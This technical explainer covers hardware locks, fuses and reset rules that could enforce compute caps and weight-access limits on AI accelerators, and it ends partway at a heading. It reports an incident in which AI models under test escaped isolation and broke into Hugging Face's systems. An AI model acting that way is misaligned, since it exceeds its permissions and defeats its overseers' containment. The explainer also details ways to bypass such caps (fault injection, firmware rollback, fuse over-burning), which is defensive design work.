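# Hardware-enforced limits on AI accelerators that software cannot override

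## What a hardware-enforced limit is, and whom it must stop

A hardware-enforced limit is a restriction that circuits inside a chip place on the chip's own use, in such a way that programs running on the machine cannot lift it. Consumer devices have carried limits of this sort for years. The examples in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) include the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and the trusted platform module, a security device that many video games use against cheating. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

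Researchers now ask whether similar circuits could enforce two kinds of limit on AI accelerators, the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. A compute cap would limit how much arithmetic the chip performs. A weight-access restriction would control which software, on which chip, can read a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. As of December 2026, no chipmaker has publicly documented an accelerator with the whole mechanism, though several of the parts are on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip counting of arithmetic operations among those that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

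### Why anyone wants these limits

The case for a compute cap starts with chips that reach countries that export controls are meant to keep them from. The controls apply to the sale. CNAS pointed out that after the sale, neither the exporter nor the US Commerce Department can reliably tell who has the chip. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

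Prosecutors now allege far larger schemes. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a California technology company over servers containing export-controlled GPUs. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that one purchase order covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. It also mentions a March 2026 case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over billions of dollars of diverted chips. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the allegations in both cases remain unproven.

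A cap built into the chip would still apply wherever the chip was taken. Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, an accelerator needs a licence, a digitally signed message that permits a certain amount of computation, and it slows down or stops once it has used that amount. A smuggler who could not get new licences would be left with chips that run slowly or not at all. The scheme needs new circuits, which can only go into new chips, so it would not limit accelerators that have already shipped.

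The weight-access restriction is meant to prevent a different theft, the copying of a model's weights. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars. Whoever copies the weights gets much of the result without that expense and can run the model without its developer's safeguards. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at level three can withstand conventional attacks but is still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

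A lock on a model's weights does not prevent copying by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had done this to American models on a large scale.

AI agents are one reason for both limits. An agent is a model that runs commands on a computer in pursuit of a goal, and people often give it broad rights on that computer because it is of little use without them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) treats such an agent as an insider threat. Ordinary access control presumes that an accountable human started each process, so authorising the human is enough to authorise the process. That presumption fails if the agent's aims diverge from those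 of an honest user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). The report describes no tampering with an accelerator, but the incident makes it hard to rely on the surrounding software to contain an agent.

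### From user program to silicon

A server built around NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, is a good worked example. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*) reconstructed much of its security design from outside by instrumenting the open-source part of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents, so some of the detail is inferred.

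The user's program is the top layer of software and is typically written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The operating system and the driver, which operates the accelerator, are below it. The driver does much of its work through registers, small storage cells in the chip whose contents control its circuits. One register might hold a clock setting and another an on/off switch. The host computer accesses the chip's control registers through a block of addresses, which spans 16 megabytes on the H100.

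Gu and colleagues write that host administrators can freely read and change control registers and GPU memory in the chip's normal mode. However, some registers may be protected even in this mode. When Gu and colleagues read through the whole register block, about 8% of the fields returned a value and about 80% returned an error code. NVIDIA does not publish what most of the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those errors came from protected registers and how many from empty addresses.

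Firmware, the layer below the driver, is updatable code that runs on small processors inside the accelerator. On the H100, one of these processors, the GPU System Processor, handles start-up and resource management. NVIDIA bundles its firmware with the driver. At start-up, the driver puts the firmware in ordinary system memory and gives the chip the firmware's location, so an untrusted host delivers the code that is supposed to sit below it.

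A signature check makes this tolerable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor on the chip starts at power-on from boot ROM, code that nobody can alter after manufacture, and finishes its own start-up before the driver loads. When the driver supplies firmware, the security processor runs the first piece only if its signature is valid, and that piece then verifies the next. The security processor is the chip's root of trust, the part on which its other security claims depend. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset.

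The last item on the list is the fuse, a one-time memory cell that nobody can restore once the manufacturer has burned it. Each H100 stores a unique identity key in fuses.

| Layer | On an H100 server | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| User program | Model code and CUDA libraries | The user, or the host's administrator |
| Operating system and driver | Linux and NVIDIA's driver | The host's administrator |
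| Firmware | Code on the chip's own processors | NVIDIA, by signing a new version; the host can only deliver it |
| Boot ROM | The security processor's first code | Nobody, after manufacture |
| Fuses | The identity key | Nobody can restore a burnt fuse |
| Circuits | Arithmetic units, registers, any lock | Nobody, short of physical work on the chip |

Software can write many of the values in registers, even though it cannot alter the circuits around them. A lock bit, a single bit of hardware state, prevents software from changing these values by blocking further writes once it is set.

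People can also access the server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to turn the power on or off and update firmware. Someone who logs in there can bypass the operating system.

### Which software?

The claim that "software cannot override" a limit is meaningful only if it specifies which software. Linux, for example, has a switch that stops the kernel, the core of the operating system, from loading additional modules. According to the kernel documentation quoted in Sysctl Explorer's *modules_disabled*, the switch "cannot be set back to false" once it is on. This restriction requires no special hardware and applies to both ordinary programs and commands from root, the administrator account. But the setting is only a value in the kernel's memory, so hostile code already running inside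 the kernel could overwrite it.

On present-day GPUs, the hardware carries out some limits that an administrator sets. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its command-line management tool, lists a maximum power limit and locked clock speeds. These physically slow the chip, and an ordinary user cannot change them. An administrator with root access can raise the power limit within the supported range, or restore the default clocks with one command.

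### Four adversaries

It helps to sort adversaries by the lowest layer they control.

The *user-level adversary* is a program or AI agent with ordinary rights, so it can send work to the accelerator but cannot replace the driver or change protected settings. Existing administrator-only settings are designed to stop this adversary, and they do unless it finds a bug that gives it more rights.

The *host-level adversary* has full control of the operating system and driver. It can write any register that the chip leaves exposed, withhold messages from the chip, and reset the GPU, which requires only root access through nvidia-smi. An agent with administrator rights starts with this level of control, as does the new owner of a smuggled server before opening the case.

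NVIDIA already offers a mode, called confidential computing, that protects a cloud customer's code and data from the host, the company that runs the machine. Gu and colleagues found that, with the mode on, 99.78% of the register fields they read returned zero and only 1,042 returned other values. So a chip can shut out its own host to a large degree. But this protection doesn't suit a compute cap, which may have to restrain the customer. Because the mode is designed to protect the customer, it leaves the customer's virtual machine with full privileges to configure the GPU.

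The *firmware-level adversary* can run its own code on the chip's internal processors or replace the firmware there. To do so, it might exploit a bug, load an old signed version with a known flaw, or steal the signing key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) observes that a valid signature shows where firmware came from, but not that it is free of vulnerabilities. A limit written in firmware does little to stop this adversary. A limit in the circuits, fuses or boot ROM can still hold, as can one that trusted code locked before the adversary's code began to run.

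The *physical adversary* has possession of the chip. This could be someone who pulls the plug, or a laboratory that disturbs the chip's voltage to cause an error it can exploit (fault injection) or opens the package and probes what is inside. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and GPU, among the threats that confidential computing must address, but exclude sophisticated ones. Weights must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs, and the H100 protects that memory only with access controls because NVIDIA considers opening the package highly impractical.

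This trade-off is sensible for a cloud data centre with guards and cameras, but much less so for a diverted chip, whose holder can work on it in private for as long as he likes. Diverted chips are the strongest reason for wanting a compute cap, so a cap has to deal with the physical attacker that current products leave out. CNAS conceded in 2024 that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ma and Forzani allow their human adversary physical access but assume that he cannot alter the circuits on the chip, which leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

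Ansari divides adversaries by resources instead, into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation-states. Both scales are needed because a state's intelligence service may start with only a user account, while a hobbyist may own the chip.

### Two senses of "reset-persistent"

Engineers sometimes call a lock "reset-persistent", which can mean two nearly opposite things. It can mean that the lock holds until the next reset. The Linux module switch works this way, since only a reboot will undo it, according to ATO Pathways' security guidance page *Disable loading and unloading of kernel modules*. The term can also mean that a setting survives a reset, as a phone keeps its chosen language after being switched off and on.

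Accelerators have both settings that reset at reboot and settings that persist. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each configurable feature of Hopper GPUs and their successors, the Blackwell generation, has an "active" value, in force for the current boot, and a "persistent" value, which the chip stores and applies on later boots. A setting's name does not always indicate whether it persists. NVIDIA's tool has a setting called persistence mode that resets to "disabled" at every reboot, while its setting for error-correcting memory survives.

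A setting that survives a reset can still be reversed. Root can turn error correction off again and reboot. ATO Pathways' remedy for the module switch is a line in a configuration file that turns it back on at each start, but a host-level adversary can delete that line and restart the machine.

An *until-reset lock* is one that software can set and only a reset can clear. It is no stronger than the control over who can cause a reset and what code runs immediately afterwards. A *permanent flag* is stored in fuses or other one-time memory and survives every reset. Nobody can reverse it, including a manufacturer that set it by mistake.

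### Fixed, set at boot, or changed while running

Limits also differ in when they take effect. The simplest is to sell a slower chip. US export rules restrict the processing performance of chips sold to certain destinations, and software cannot unlock capacity that a chip does not have. But Ma and Forzani point out that such a chip cannot run frontier AI for anyone, even for legitimate uses.

A limit set at boot leaves the chip's full capacity in place and fixes how much of it is available each time the chip starts. Confidential computing mode works this way. Its setting can be stored in a rewritable memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect only after the next reset. If a cap worked the same way, anyone able to rewrite the stored value and restart the chip could remove the cap, unless a lower-level mechanism checked the value first.

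A limit that changes while the chip runs is the most flexible kind. It could draw down an allowance as the chip works, or throttle the chip by withholding part of its hardware, which Ma and Forzani have tried in simulation. But it needs a path for new orders to reach the circuit, and an adversary can attack that path. Ma and Forzani would require a cryptographic check on any order from outside, which guards against forgery but not against a host that fails to pass on an order to slow down. An allowance that expires unless someone renews it is safer in this respect, because blocking the renewal messages leaves the chip with less computation.

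## Building a lock that software cannot undo

When boot code writes a limit into a register, other software can later overwrite it unless a lock bit blocks the write. The technique is old and common. A Texas Instruments (2019) manual for a family of microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip) describes it in a few lines. Once software sets the lock bits, the chip blocks writes to certain critical registers, and only a reset unlocks them.

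### A bit that moves in one direction

A simple lock bit starts at 1, which means "writable". Software can change it to 0, which means "locked", but cannot change it back. Let Q be the bit's present value. Let W be 1 when software writes to the bit and 0 when it does not, and let D be the value that software sends. Then:

`next Q = Q AND (D OR NOT W)`

Without a write, the part in brackets equals 1, so Q does not change. During a write, that part equals D, so the next value of Q is Q AND D, which can be 1 only if Q was already 1.

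| Q now | What software does | Next Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (writable) | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 (writable) | Writes 1 | 1 |
| 1 (writable) | Writes 0 | 0 |
| 0 (locked) | Nothing | 0 |
| 0 (locked) | Writes 0 | 0 |
| 0 (locked) | Writes 1 | 0 |

When the lock bit is 0, software cannot change it to 1 by writing a 1, as it could with an ordinary register. The bit stays at 0 until a reset returns it to 1.

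The bit has no effect by itself. It has to control the register it guards, and it does so through that register's write signal, the wire that tells the register to store whatever number is on its inputs. The designer puts an AND gate on this wire:

`write signal = write request AND Q`

While Q is 0, the write signal stays at 0 and the guarded register keeps its contents. This check uses no code, so an adversary has none to patch or skip.

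The gate's position matters because software can sometimes reach one register through several addresses. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip that can serve as a root of trust. Its *Register Tool* describes a module with registers at addresses up to 0x84. The module uses only the lowest eight address bits, so a request to 0x184 also reaches the register at 0x84. A check that compared full addresses could miss the second address, but a gate on the register's own write signal controls writes through either address.

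Some features that manufacturers call locks are much weaker. Microchip's *User-OTP Write Protect* describes a register that ignores writes until software performs an unlock sequence. This prevents accidental writes, but a hostile program with the same access can also perform the sequence. Only the register's local lock bits would help against the host-level adversary. Once software sets one, later writes have no effect until reset, even after the unlock sequence.

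### OpenTitan's write-enable registers

OpenTitan publishes bit-level details of its locks, which makes it a better case to study than any commercial accelerator. To protect a register, a designer names a second register that must hold "true" before a write to the first can go through. This second register is conventionally called REGWEN, for "register write enable", and it can guard several registers.

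OpenTitan's *Registers* lists the locks around the chip's main processor. One of them, IBUS_REGWEN, is a single bit that guards the settings for redirecting the processor's instruction fetches from one range of addresses to another. It resets to 1, and when it is 0, those settings stay fixed until the next reset. The lock covers the redirection's on/off switch, the range of addresses and the destination. If it covered only the destination, hostile software could turn the redirection off. A compute cap would have the same problem if its designer locked the limit but let software turn off the throttle that enforces it.

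OpenTitan's documentation is inconsistent about how software closes these locks. According to the register-tool manual, they must have the type "rw1c", meaning that software clears the bit by writing a 1, and the tool reports an error for any other type. But IBUS_REGWEN and the chip's other software-controlled write-enable registers have the type "rw0c", which software clears by writing a 0. The register pages describe the actual chip, so the manual is probably out of date. Either type makes a sound lock, because software can clear the bit but cannot set it again. However, boot code written from the manual would write a 1 to close the lock, which would leave an rw0c lock open.

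The circuit code agrees with the register pages. OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Instance*, a report on simulated tests, includes the line that computes the next value of two locks on clock settings:

`(de ? d : q) & (we ? wd : '1)`

The right half, the bracketed part of the formula above, gives the written value during a write and 1 otherwise. The left half gives the bit's present value, q, unless another circuit on the chip is writing to the bit, in which case it gives that circuit's value, d. For these two locks, the report marks the case of a hardware write as unreachable, which leaves exactly the rule in the truth table. If a designer connected another circuit to that input, the circuit could set the bit back to 1, so a reviewer has to check what both hardware and software can do to a lock.

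Some OpenTitan locks reopen without a reset. OpenTitan's *Registers* for the one-time memory controller lists DIRECT_ACCESS_REGWEN, which the hardware sets to 0 during each memory operation and then restores. This prevents changes partway through an operation, but it means that the name REGWEN does not guarantee a lock that lasts until reset. The type label does not guarantee one either, because designers can build a register's storage outside the automatically generated circuits. OpenTitan's manual warns that nothing then ensures that the custom circuit behaves as labeled.

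OpenTitan also has a feature that lets software return chosen registers to their reset values without resetting the chip. Using it on a lock would let software undo the lock, but the register tool doesn't support the feature for REGWEN registers or the registers they guard.

### Holding an accelerator at 40 out of 100

Suppose an accelerator has a register, LIMIT, that holds a number from 0 to 100, and circuits that throttle the chip to that percentage of its full speed. A lock bit controls whether software can change LIMIT. No chipmaker has documented such a register, but the logic would be the same as in OpenTitan.

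| Event | LIMIT afterwards | Lock bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 1 |
| Boot code writes 40 to LIMIT | 40 | 1 |
| Boot code writes 0 to the lock bit | 40 | 0 |
| Boot code starts the driver | 40 | 0 |
| Driver writes 100 to LIMIT | 40 | 0 |
| Driver writes 1 to the lock bit | 40 | 0 |
| Driver writes 100 to LIMIT again | 40 | 0 |
| Reset | 0 | 1 |

To write 100, the driver sends LIMIT's address and the number 100 to the chip. The chip matches the address to LIMIT and sets LIMIT's write request to 1. The AND gate combines this request with the lock bit, which is 0, and outputs 0, so LIMIT does not store the 100. The driver then tries to reopen the lock, but 0 AND 1 is 0, so the lock bit stays 0 and the driver's next attempt to write to LIMIT fails in the same way.

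A driver that writes to a locked register may receive no error message. STMicroelectronics' *Boot and security control (BSEC)*, a chapter from the manual of an STM32 microcontroller, specifies that the chip silently ignores such writes. An attempt to set a lock also fails silently while the fuse controller is busy, so boot code that did not check that the lock was set could start the driver with the lock still open.

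Careful boot code would therefore close the lock, read both registers back, and start the driver only if it found 40 and 0. If it read LIMIT before closing the lock, another processor on the chip could change the number in between.

The lock preserves whatever number has been written, even a wrong one. If a bug makes the boot code write 100, the lock will hold the chip at 100. Hostile code that ran early enough could also lock the number at 0, making the accelerator useless until the next reset.

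### Surviving a flipped bit

A single error can open a one-bit lock, because flipping the stored 0 to a 1 makes LIMIT writable again. An adversary can sometimes cause such an error by fault injection. The same kind of error can just as easily change the number in LIMIT without changing the lock bit. For example, 40 is 00101000 in binary, and flipping the bit worth 64 gives 01101000, or 104, which is above the chip's full speed.

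OpenTitan's register tool allows the lock bit, REGWEN, to be spread over four bits, with 0110 for true and 1001 for false. The two patterns differ in every position, so flipping one, two or three bits cannot turn one into the other. All zeros and all ones are also invalid, which helps because OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* treat them as easier for an attacker to force.

The extra bits are useful only if the circuit treats all 14 invalid patterns as "locked". If it treated everything except 1001 as "writable", a single flipped bit would still open the lock. OpenTitan's CHERIOT_LOCK register handles this well. It fixes the choice between two memory-protection modes when software writes the four-bit pattern for true. Any other value puts the switch into an error state, which raises an alarm and makes the optional mode unavailable until reset.

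Most of OpenTitan's own locks don't use this protection. The write-enable locks around the processor and the one-time memory are all one bit wide, including one that guards a four-bit setting. A compute cap based on this design should probably use the wider version, because the owner of a smuggled accelerator has more reason to attack the lock.

OpenTitan offers shadow registers to protect the number itself by keeping two copies. Software has to write 40 twice. The first write changes only the spare copy, and the chip continues to use the old number. If the second write matches, the working copy changes to 40; otherwise, the chip reports an error and keeps the old number. From then on, a circuit continuously compares the two copies, and a mismatch triggers an alarm that OpenTitan classes as fatal. The working copy holds 40 as 00101000, while the spare holds every bit inverted, as 11010111,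 so a disturbance that pushes nearby bits in the same direction is unlikely to leave the copies in agreement.

The copies also have separate reset wires, so an attacker who resets only one causes a mismatch. A disturbance on the chip's main reset line could still reset both together without an alarm. OpenTitan therefore strongly recommends a reset value that permits little, which is why LIMIT starts at 0 in the example. Shadow registers take up more chip area and complicate the software, so OpenTitan advises using them sparingly. A cap that boot code writes once per start would be a reasonable use for one.

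The tools that turn a circuit description into a layout also pose a risk, because they simplify circuits automatically. OpenTitan's guidelines warn that they may remove duplicate logic as redundant, so the chip can lack a protection that is present in the published design.

### Locks that outlast a reset

All the locks described so far open at reset, so a restriction that has to last longer needs a permanent flag. STMicroelectronics' chip has about 12,000 fuse bits. Each starts at 0, and software with the right privileges can change it to 1 but never back to 0.

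A number stored in these fuses can still be changed by someone able to program them. Suppose the manufacturer burns the limit of 40 as the binary number 00101000. Someone who wanted a limit of 100, which is 01100100, could burn the two extra bits it needs. The result would be 01101100, or 108, so the limit would rise even though every fuse changed only in its permitted direction.

STMicroelectronics provides a permanent programming lock that stops further burning in a chosen 32-bit word. An alternative is to choose an encoding in which each additional burnt fuse tightens the restriction. An accelerator could have ten fuses, each of which takes 10 points off the limit. Burning six would set it to 40. Burning a seventh would lower it to 30, and nothing could return it to 50. The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, follows this principle for some of its start-up features, which have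 separate fuses for "enable" and "disable". According to Embassy's *Module regs*, the disable fuse always wins. (Embassy is an open-source project that writes software for microcontrollers.)

A burnt fuse also may not control the chip directly. At reset, STMicroelectronics' chip copies some fuse words into registers, which software can read faster. Software can then overwrite most of these copies without changing the fuses, so a limit could be 40 in the fuses but 100 in the register the chip uses. To prevent this, the manufacturer has to combine the permanent fuse with a lock on the copy that lasts until the next reset.

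STMicroelectronics offers several such locks, which it calls "sticky". For each fuse word, software can block burning, overwriting the copy or reloading it from the fuses until the next cold or warm reset. The sticky bits use the opposite values from OpenTitan's. They start at 0, and software can only change them to 1, which means locked. Only code that the chip classes as both secure and privileged can set them, so an ordinary program cannot lock the owner out.

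On OpenTitan, an attempt to clear a burnt bit produces an error and may leave the word in an inconsistent state. According to the documentation, software should write each word only once, because a second write can make the whole device useless. Software locks a section of OpenTitan's one-time memory against writing by storing a checksum for it, but OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* notes that the lock takes effect only after the next reset. Code that burned a limit this way would have to restart the chip before letting anyone else use it.

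#### One-way counters

A row of fuses can serve as a counter that only goes up if each step burns one more bit. STMicroelectronics uses such a counter for what it calls an epoch, and raising the epoch makes every key that the chip derived in earlier epochs unusable. A chip can also use this kind of counter to prevent rollback, by refusing firmware whose version number is below the count.

This kind of counter has a fixed number of steps. An adversary who can advance it could use up the remaining steps or block firmware the owner still needs, but cannot undo earlier steps.

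Some one-way counters return to their starting point at reset. An STMicroelectronics chip, for example, numbers its boot stages from 0 to 3 and lets software move only to a higher stage. It stores the four stages as 0xB4, 0x51, 0x8A and 0x6F, any two of which differ in at least five of their eight bits.

#### Life-cycle states

A life-cycle state is a permanent setting that controls many functions at once. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* for the life-cycle controller describe a chip that leaves fabrication in a "raw" state with all functions disabled. It then moves through test states, where debugging is enabled, to a development or production state. Some moves require a 128-bit secret token. The chip allows at most 24 moves over its lifetime, including failed attempts, so guessing the token is impractical. A production chip can normally move to a state for returned devices, but the manufacturer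 can choose a final production state that rules this out.

STMicroelectronics uses a simpler pair of states, open and closed. Someone with a 128-bit password can reopen a closed chip for failure analysis. The chip allows up to four reopenings, and its owner can burn fuses to reduce this to one or none. The password is zero by default, and STMicroelectronics advises changing it.

Reopening the chip makes the secrets in its protected fuses inaccessible. This helps protect a weight key from theft, but it does little to stop someone from defeating a compute cap. The owner of a smuggled accelerator wants its arithmetic units and would accept losing the secrets, unless the chip needed one of them to run at full speed.

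### Starting from a fused level

The RP2350 combines both kinds of lock. Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) explains that the chip divides its 8 kilobytes of one-time memory into 128-byte pages, each with a hard lock and a soft lock. A hard lock removes read or write access permanently, while a soft lock removes it until the one-time memory resets.

At each reset, the hardware loads the soft locks from the permanent ones. According to Embassy's *Struct SwLock*, the chip then ORs anything software writes with the current value, so a 1 in the register stays 1 until the next reset. Software can therefore only add to the access restrictions that the fuses set for a page.

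The permanent levels use a "thermometer" code, in which each stricter level burns another bit. According to Embassy's *Struct rp_pac::otp_data_raw::regs::PageLock1*, the chip keeps three copies of the bits and takes a majority vote, so one bad copy does not change the result. The same word also contains lock bits for bootloaders, the programs that load other programs. These bits are equally permanent but have no effect on the hardware, so they restrict nothing unless a bootloader reads them and acts on them.

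Raspberry Pi designed the RP2350 so that resetting the one-time memory also resets the processors. A program that resets the memory to clear the soft locks therefore stops running at the moment they open. If software could reset the memory alone, a hostile program could clear the locks and then read the data they protected.

A compute cap could follow the same pattern, using numbers instead of access levels. The hardware would load LIMIT from fuses at reset and afterwards accept only reductions:

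`next LIMIT = the smaller of LIMIT and the number written`

If the fuses held 60, LIMIT would start at 60. Boot code could lower it to 40, and a later attempt to write 100 would leave it at 40. An adversary whose code ran before the boot code could set LIMIT no higher than 60. The design would not need a separate lock bit for LIMIT, but any program that can write to LIMIT could slow the chip until the next reset, so access to the register would still need some protection.

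Manufacturers can also let customers choose how permanent a lock is. Microchip's *Security Features* describes regions of flash memory that a customer can protect permanently, until reset, or with a setting that code can turn on and off.

| Mechanism | Who can set it | What clears it | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until-reset lock bit | Code with access to the lock register | A reset | A few gates and one bit of storage | Early code never sets it, or an adversary resets the chip |
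| Permanent flag | The manufacturer, or code allowed to burn fuses | Nothing | One-time memory; mistakes are permanent | Software overwrites a working copy, or the chip misreads the fuse |
| One-way counter in fuses | Code allowed to burn fuses | Nothing | One or more fuses per step | It runs out of steps, or an adversary advances it too far |
| Life-cycle state | The manufacturer, or whoever holds the token | Only a permitted move to another state | A controller and safe storage of tokens | The token leaks or keeps its default value |
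| Fused level that software can tighten | The manufacturer sets the level; software tightens it | A reset removes only what software added | Fuses as well as registers | The manufacturer leaves the fuses blank, so it is only an until-reset lock |

Chips can misread fuses in practice. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes how a fault in the power supply can make the RP2350 receive old data instead of the fuse's value.

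### Trusting whatever runs first

The lock in the 40-of-100 example stops the driver completely once it closes, but the limit still depends on the code that runs between the reset and that point. That code can write 100 and lock it in place, or leave the lock open for the driver.

Boot ROM is the safest code to enforce the lock because nobody can alter it. This also means that nobody can fix its bugs, and that it would have to read any limit the manufacturer chooses later from fuses or a signed message.

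If updatable firmware sets the lock instead, the manufacturer can correct mistakes and change the limit, but everyone who relies on the limit must trust every firmware version the chip will accept. If a chipmaker introduced a cap through an update, its older firmware would still carry a valid signature and would contain no cap. Without rollback protection, the firmware-level adversary could load the old version and run the chip at 100.

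STMicroelectronics' four boot stages show how a designer can reduce this trust. Stage 0 is hardware or ROM, stage 1 is STMicroelectronics' own code, stage 2 is code signed by the maker of the finished product, and stage 3 is the application. Each stage has to hide the secrets it used before starting the next, and they stay hidden until the chip boots again. By the same logic, the earliest stage that has the correct limit should lock it, because each stage that runs before then adds code that could contain a bug.

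Hardware that reads its settings directly from fuses removes even the first stage from the list. The RP2350 has circuits that reset the chip when they detect tampering with its voltage or clock. Software can turn them on, but Raspberry Pi recommends doing so through one-time memory so that they work before the processor runs any code.

### Starting open or starting closed

An until-reset lock like OpenTitan's IBUS_REGWEN starts open and depends on early code to close it. If that code crashes, or an attacker makes the processor skip one instruction, the lock stays open. OpenTitan's guidelines recommend the opposite general policy, in which a chip starts with the least privilege and gains more through approvals.

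If LIMIT has a reset value of 0, the accelerator does no work when the boot code fails to run and nothing replaces it. But hostile code that runs before the lock closes can change the 0 to 100, because LIMIT is writable until then. To prevent this, the lock has to start closed and open only when some condition is met, such as a circuit verifying a signature on the new limit.

The strength of such a lock depends on the condition that opens it. OpenTitan's TRANSITION_REGWEN, which guards the registers for changing life-cycle state, starts at 0, and software can read it but not write it. The hardware changes it to 1 when software claims exclusive use of those registers, which software does by writing a certain value to another register. This step keeps two programs from interfering with each other but does not check whether either has permission. Protection against unauthorised changes comes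 from the 128-bit token that some state changes require.

Starting closed also changes who suffers from a fault. If a lock that starts open fails, the accelerator may run without a limit, and its owner may not notice. A government that wants a compute cap will worry more about this failure. A chipmaker will worry more about the failure of a lock that starts closed, which leaves a legitimate customer with an expensive chip that does nothing. One compromise is a low but usable starting limit. An accelerator that started at 10 could still check its own firmware and report a fault, but would be of little use to a smuggler.

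## Deciding what counts as a reset

An until-reset lock stays closed until a reset, but a chip can reset in many ways. Some resets clear almost everything, while others restart one processor or one block of circuits and leave the rest running. The same lock may open after one kind of reset and stay closed after another, so its designer has to specify exactly which events open it.

### What a reset reaches

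A reset is an electrical signal that forces a set of storage cells to starting values the designer chose. Cells that the signal does not reach keep their contents. Cutting the power also clears ordinary registers, but a large chip has several power supplies, and turning one off can leave the others on.

A lock bit and the register it guards may therefore react differently to the same event. Take the earlier example of an accelerator whose LIMIT register holds 40 behind a closed lock:

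| Lock after the event | LIMIT after the event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 40 | The cap continues |
| Open | 0 | The chip does no work until boot code, or hostile code, writes a new limit |
| Open | 40 | Any software that can reach LIMIT can write 100 |
| Closed | 0 | The chip does no work, and only a more thorough reset can fix it |

The last case is merely a nuisance because LIMIT resets to 0. If the designer had chosen 100, the same event would lock the accelerator at full speed.

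A cold reset follows a loss of power, while a warm reset leaves the power on. Many chips can also reset a single processor core, and a host computer can often reset one device on its bus without restarting itself. A watchdog timer resets the chip when software stops responding, so a hostile program may be able to trigger a reset by hanging on purpose.

Power-saving modes create more cases. In sleep, a computer turns off most of its parts but keeps its main memory powered. In hibernation, it copies that memory to disk and turns off completely. A chip can also cut power to one idle block and restore it moments later, which engineers call power gating. If the lock is inside that block, it could open while the driver is running, and no boot code would run to close it. A designer can avoid this by putting the lock in a part of the chip that always has power.

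A brown-out is a dip in the supply voltage. Most chips have a detector that resets them when this happens, but a very short dip might corrupt a few cells without triggering the detector, and an attacker can cause such dips deliberately. A driver may also reset a block's registers to their starting values, though OpenTitan excludes its locks from this kind of reset.

Secrets in memory need separate attention because on-chip memory (SRAM) often has no reset wire. A warm reset can therefore restart every processor and still leave a key or part of a model in SRAM.

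### How the TPM defines its restarts

The trusted platform module (TPM), a small security device found in most PCs and servers, has unusually exact rules for what counts as a reset. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry standard, defines three kinds of restart by the commands the TPM receives before and after it loses power.

Before the power goes off, system software can send the TPM a Shutdown command with one of two options. With STATE, the TPM saves most of its working state in permanent memory, and with CLEAR, it saves very little. When the power returns, the boot firmware sends a Startup command with CLEAR to request a fresh start or STATE to request that the TPM restore what it saved.

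| Name | Shutdown | Startup | Usual occasion | Read lock marked READ_STCLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM Reset | CLEAR, or no command | CLEAR | Reboot | Opens |
| TPM Restart | STATE | CLEAR | Waking from hibernation | Opens |
| TPM Resume | STATE | STATE | Waking from sleep | Stays closed |

The read lock in the last column protects a small area of the TPM's permanent memory. If whoever created the area gave it the READ_STCLEAR attribute, software can temporarily block all further reads. Boot code could read a disk key, set the lock and then start an operating system that cannot read the key.

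*Class TPM2_NV_ReadLock_REQUEST*, a reference page for programmers, also explains that a Startup with the CLEAR option opens the lock. The lock therefore opens when a computer wakes from hibernation, even though the user's programs carry on where they left off. This is reasonable because the boot code runs again and can close the lock. When a computer wakes from sleep, the firmware does as little work as possible before returning to the operating system, so the lock has to stay closed.

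Less careful wording can hide this difference. The manual page for *tpm2_nvreadlock*, a command in the widely used tpm2-tools set, says that the lock opens when the TPM "is restarted". The standard uses "TPM Restart" only for the hibernation case, but in ordinary English the phrase could cover all three cases. Someone who used this lock to protect a weight key could not tell from the manual page whether sleep would expose the key.

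One type of TPM write lock is meant to last until someone deletes the memory area it protects. But if nobody has ever written to the area, a TPM Reset or Restart removes even this lock. The exception prevents anyone from creating an area that can never hold data, but it also means that boot code cannot permanently lock an empty area.

When the TPM's saved state cannot be relied on, a fresh start is safer. TPM code hosted by Linaro, an organisation that develops software for Arm chips, performs a TPM Restart only if the permanent memory is in order. Otherwise it treats the event as a full Reset.

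#### Resetting the lock and its guard together

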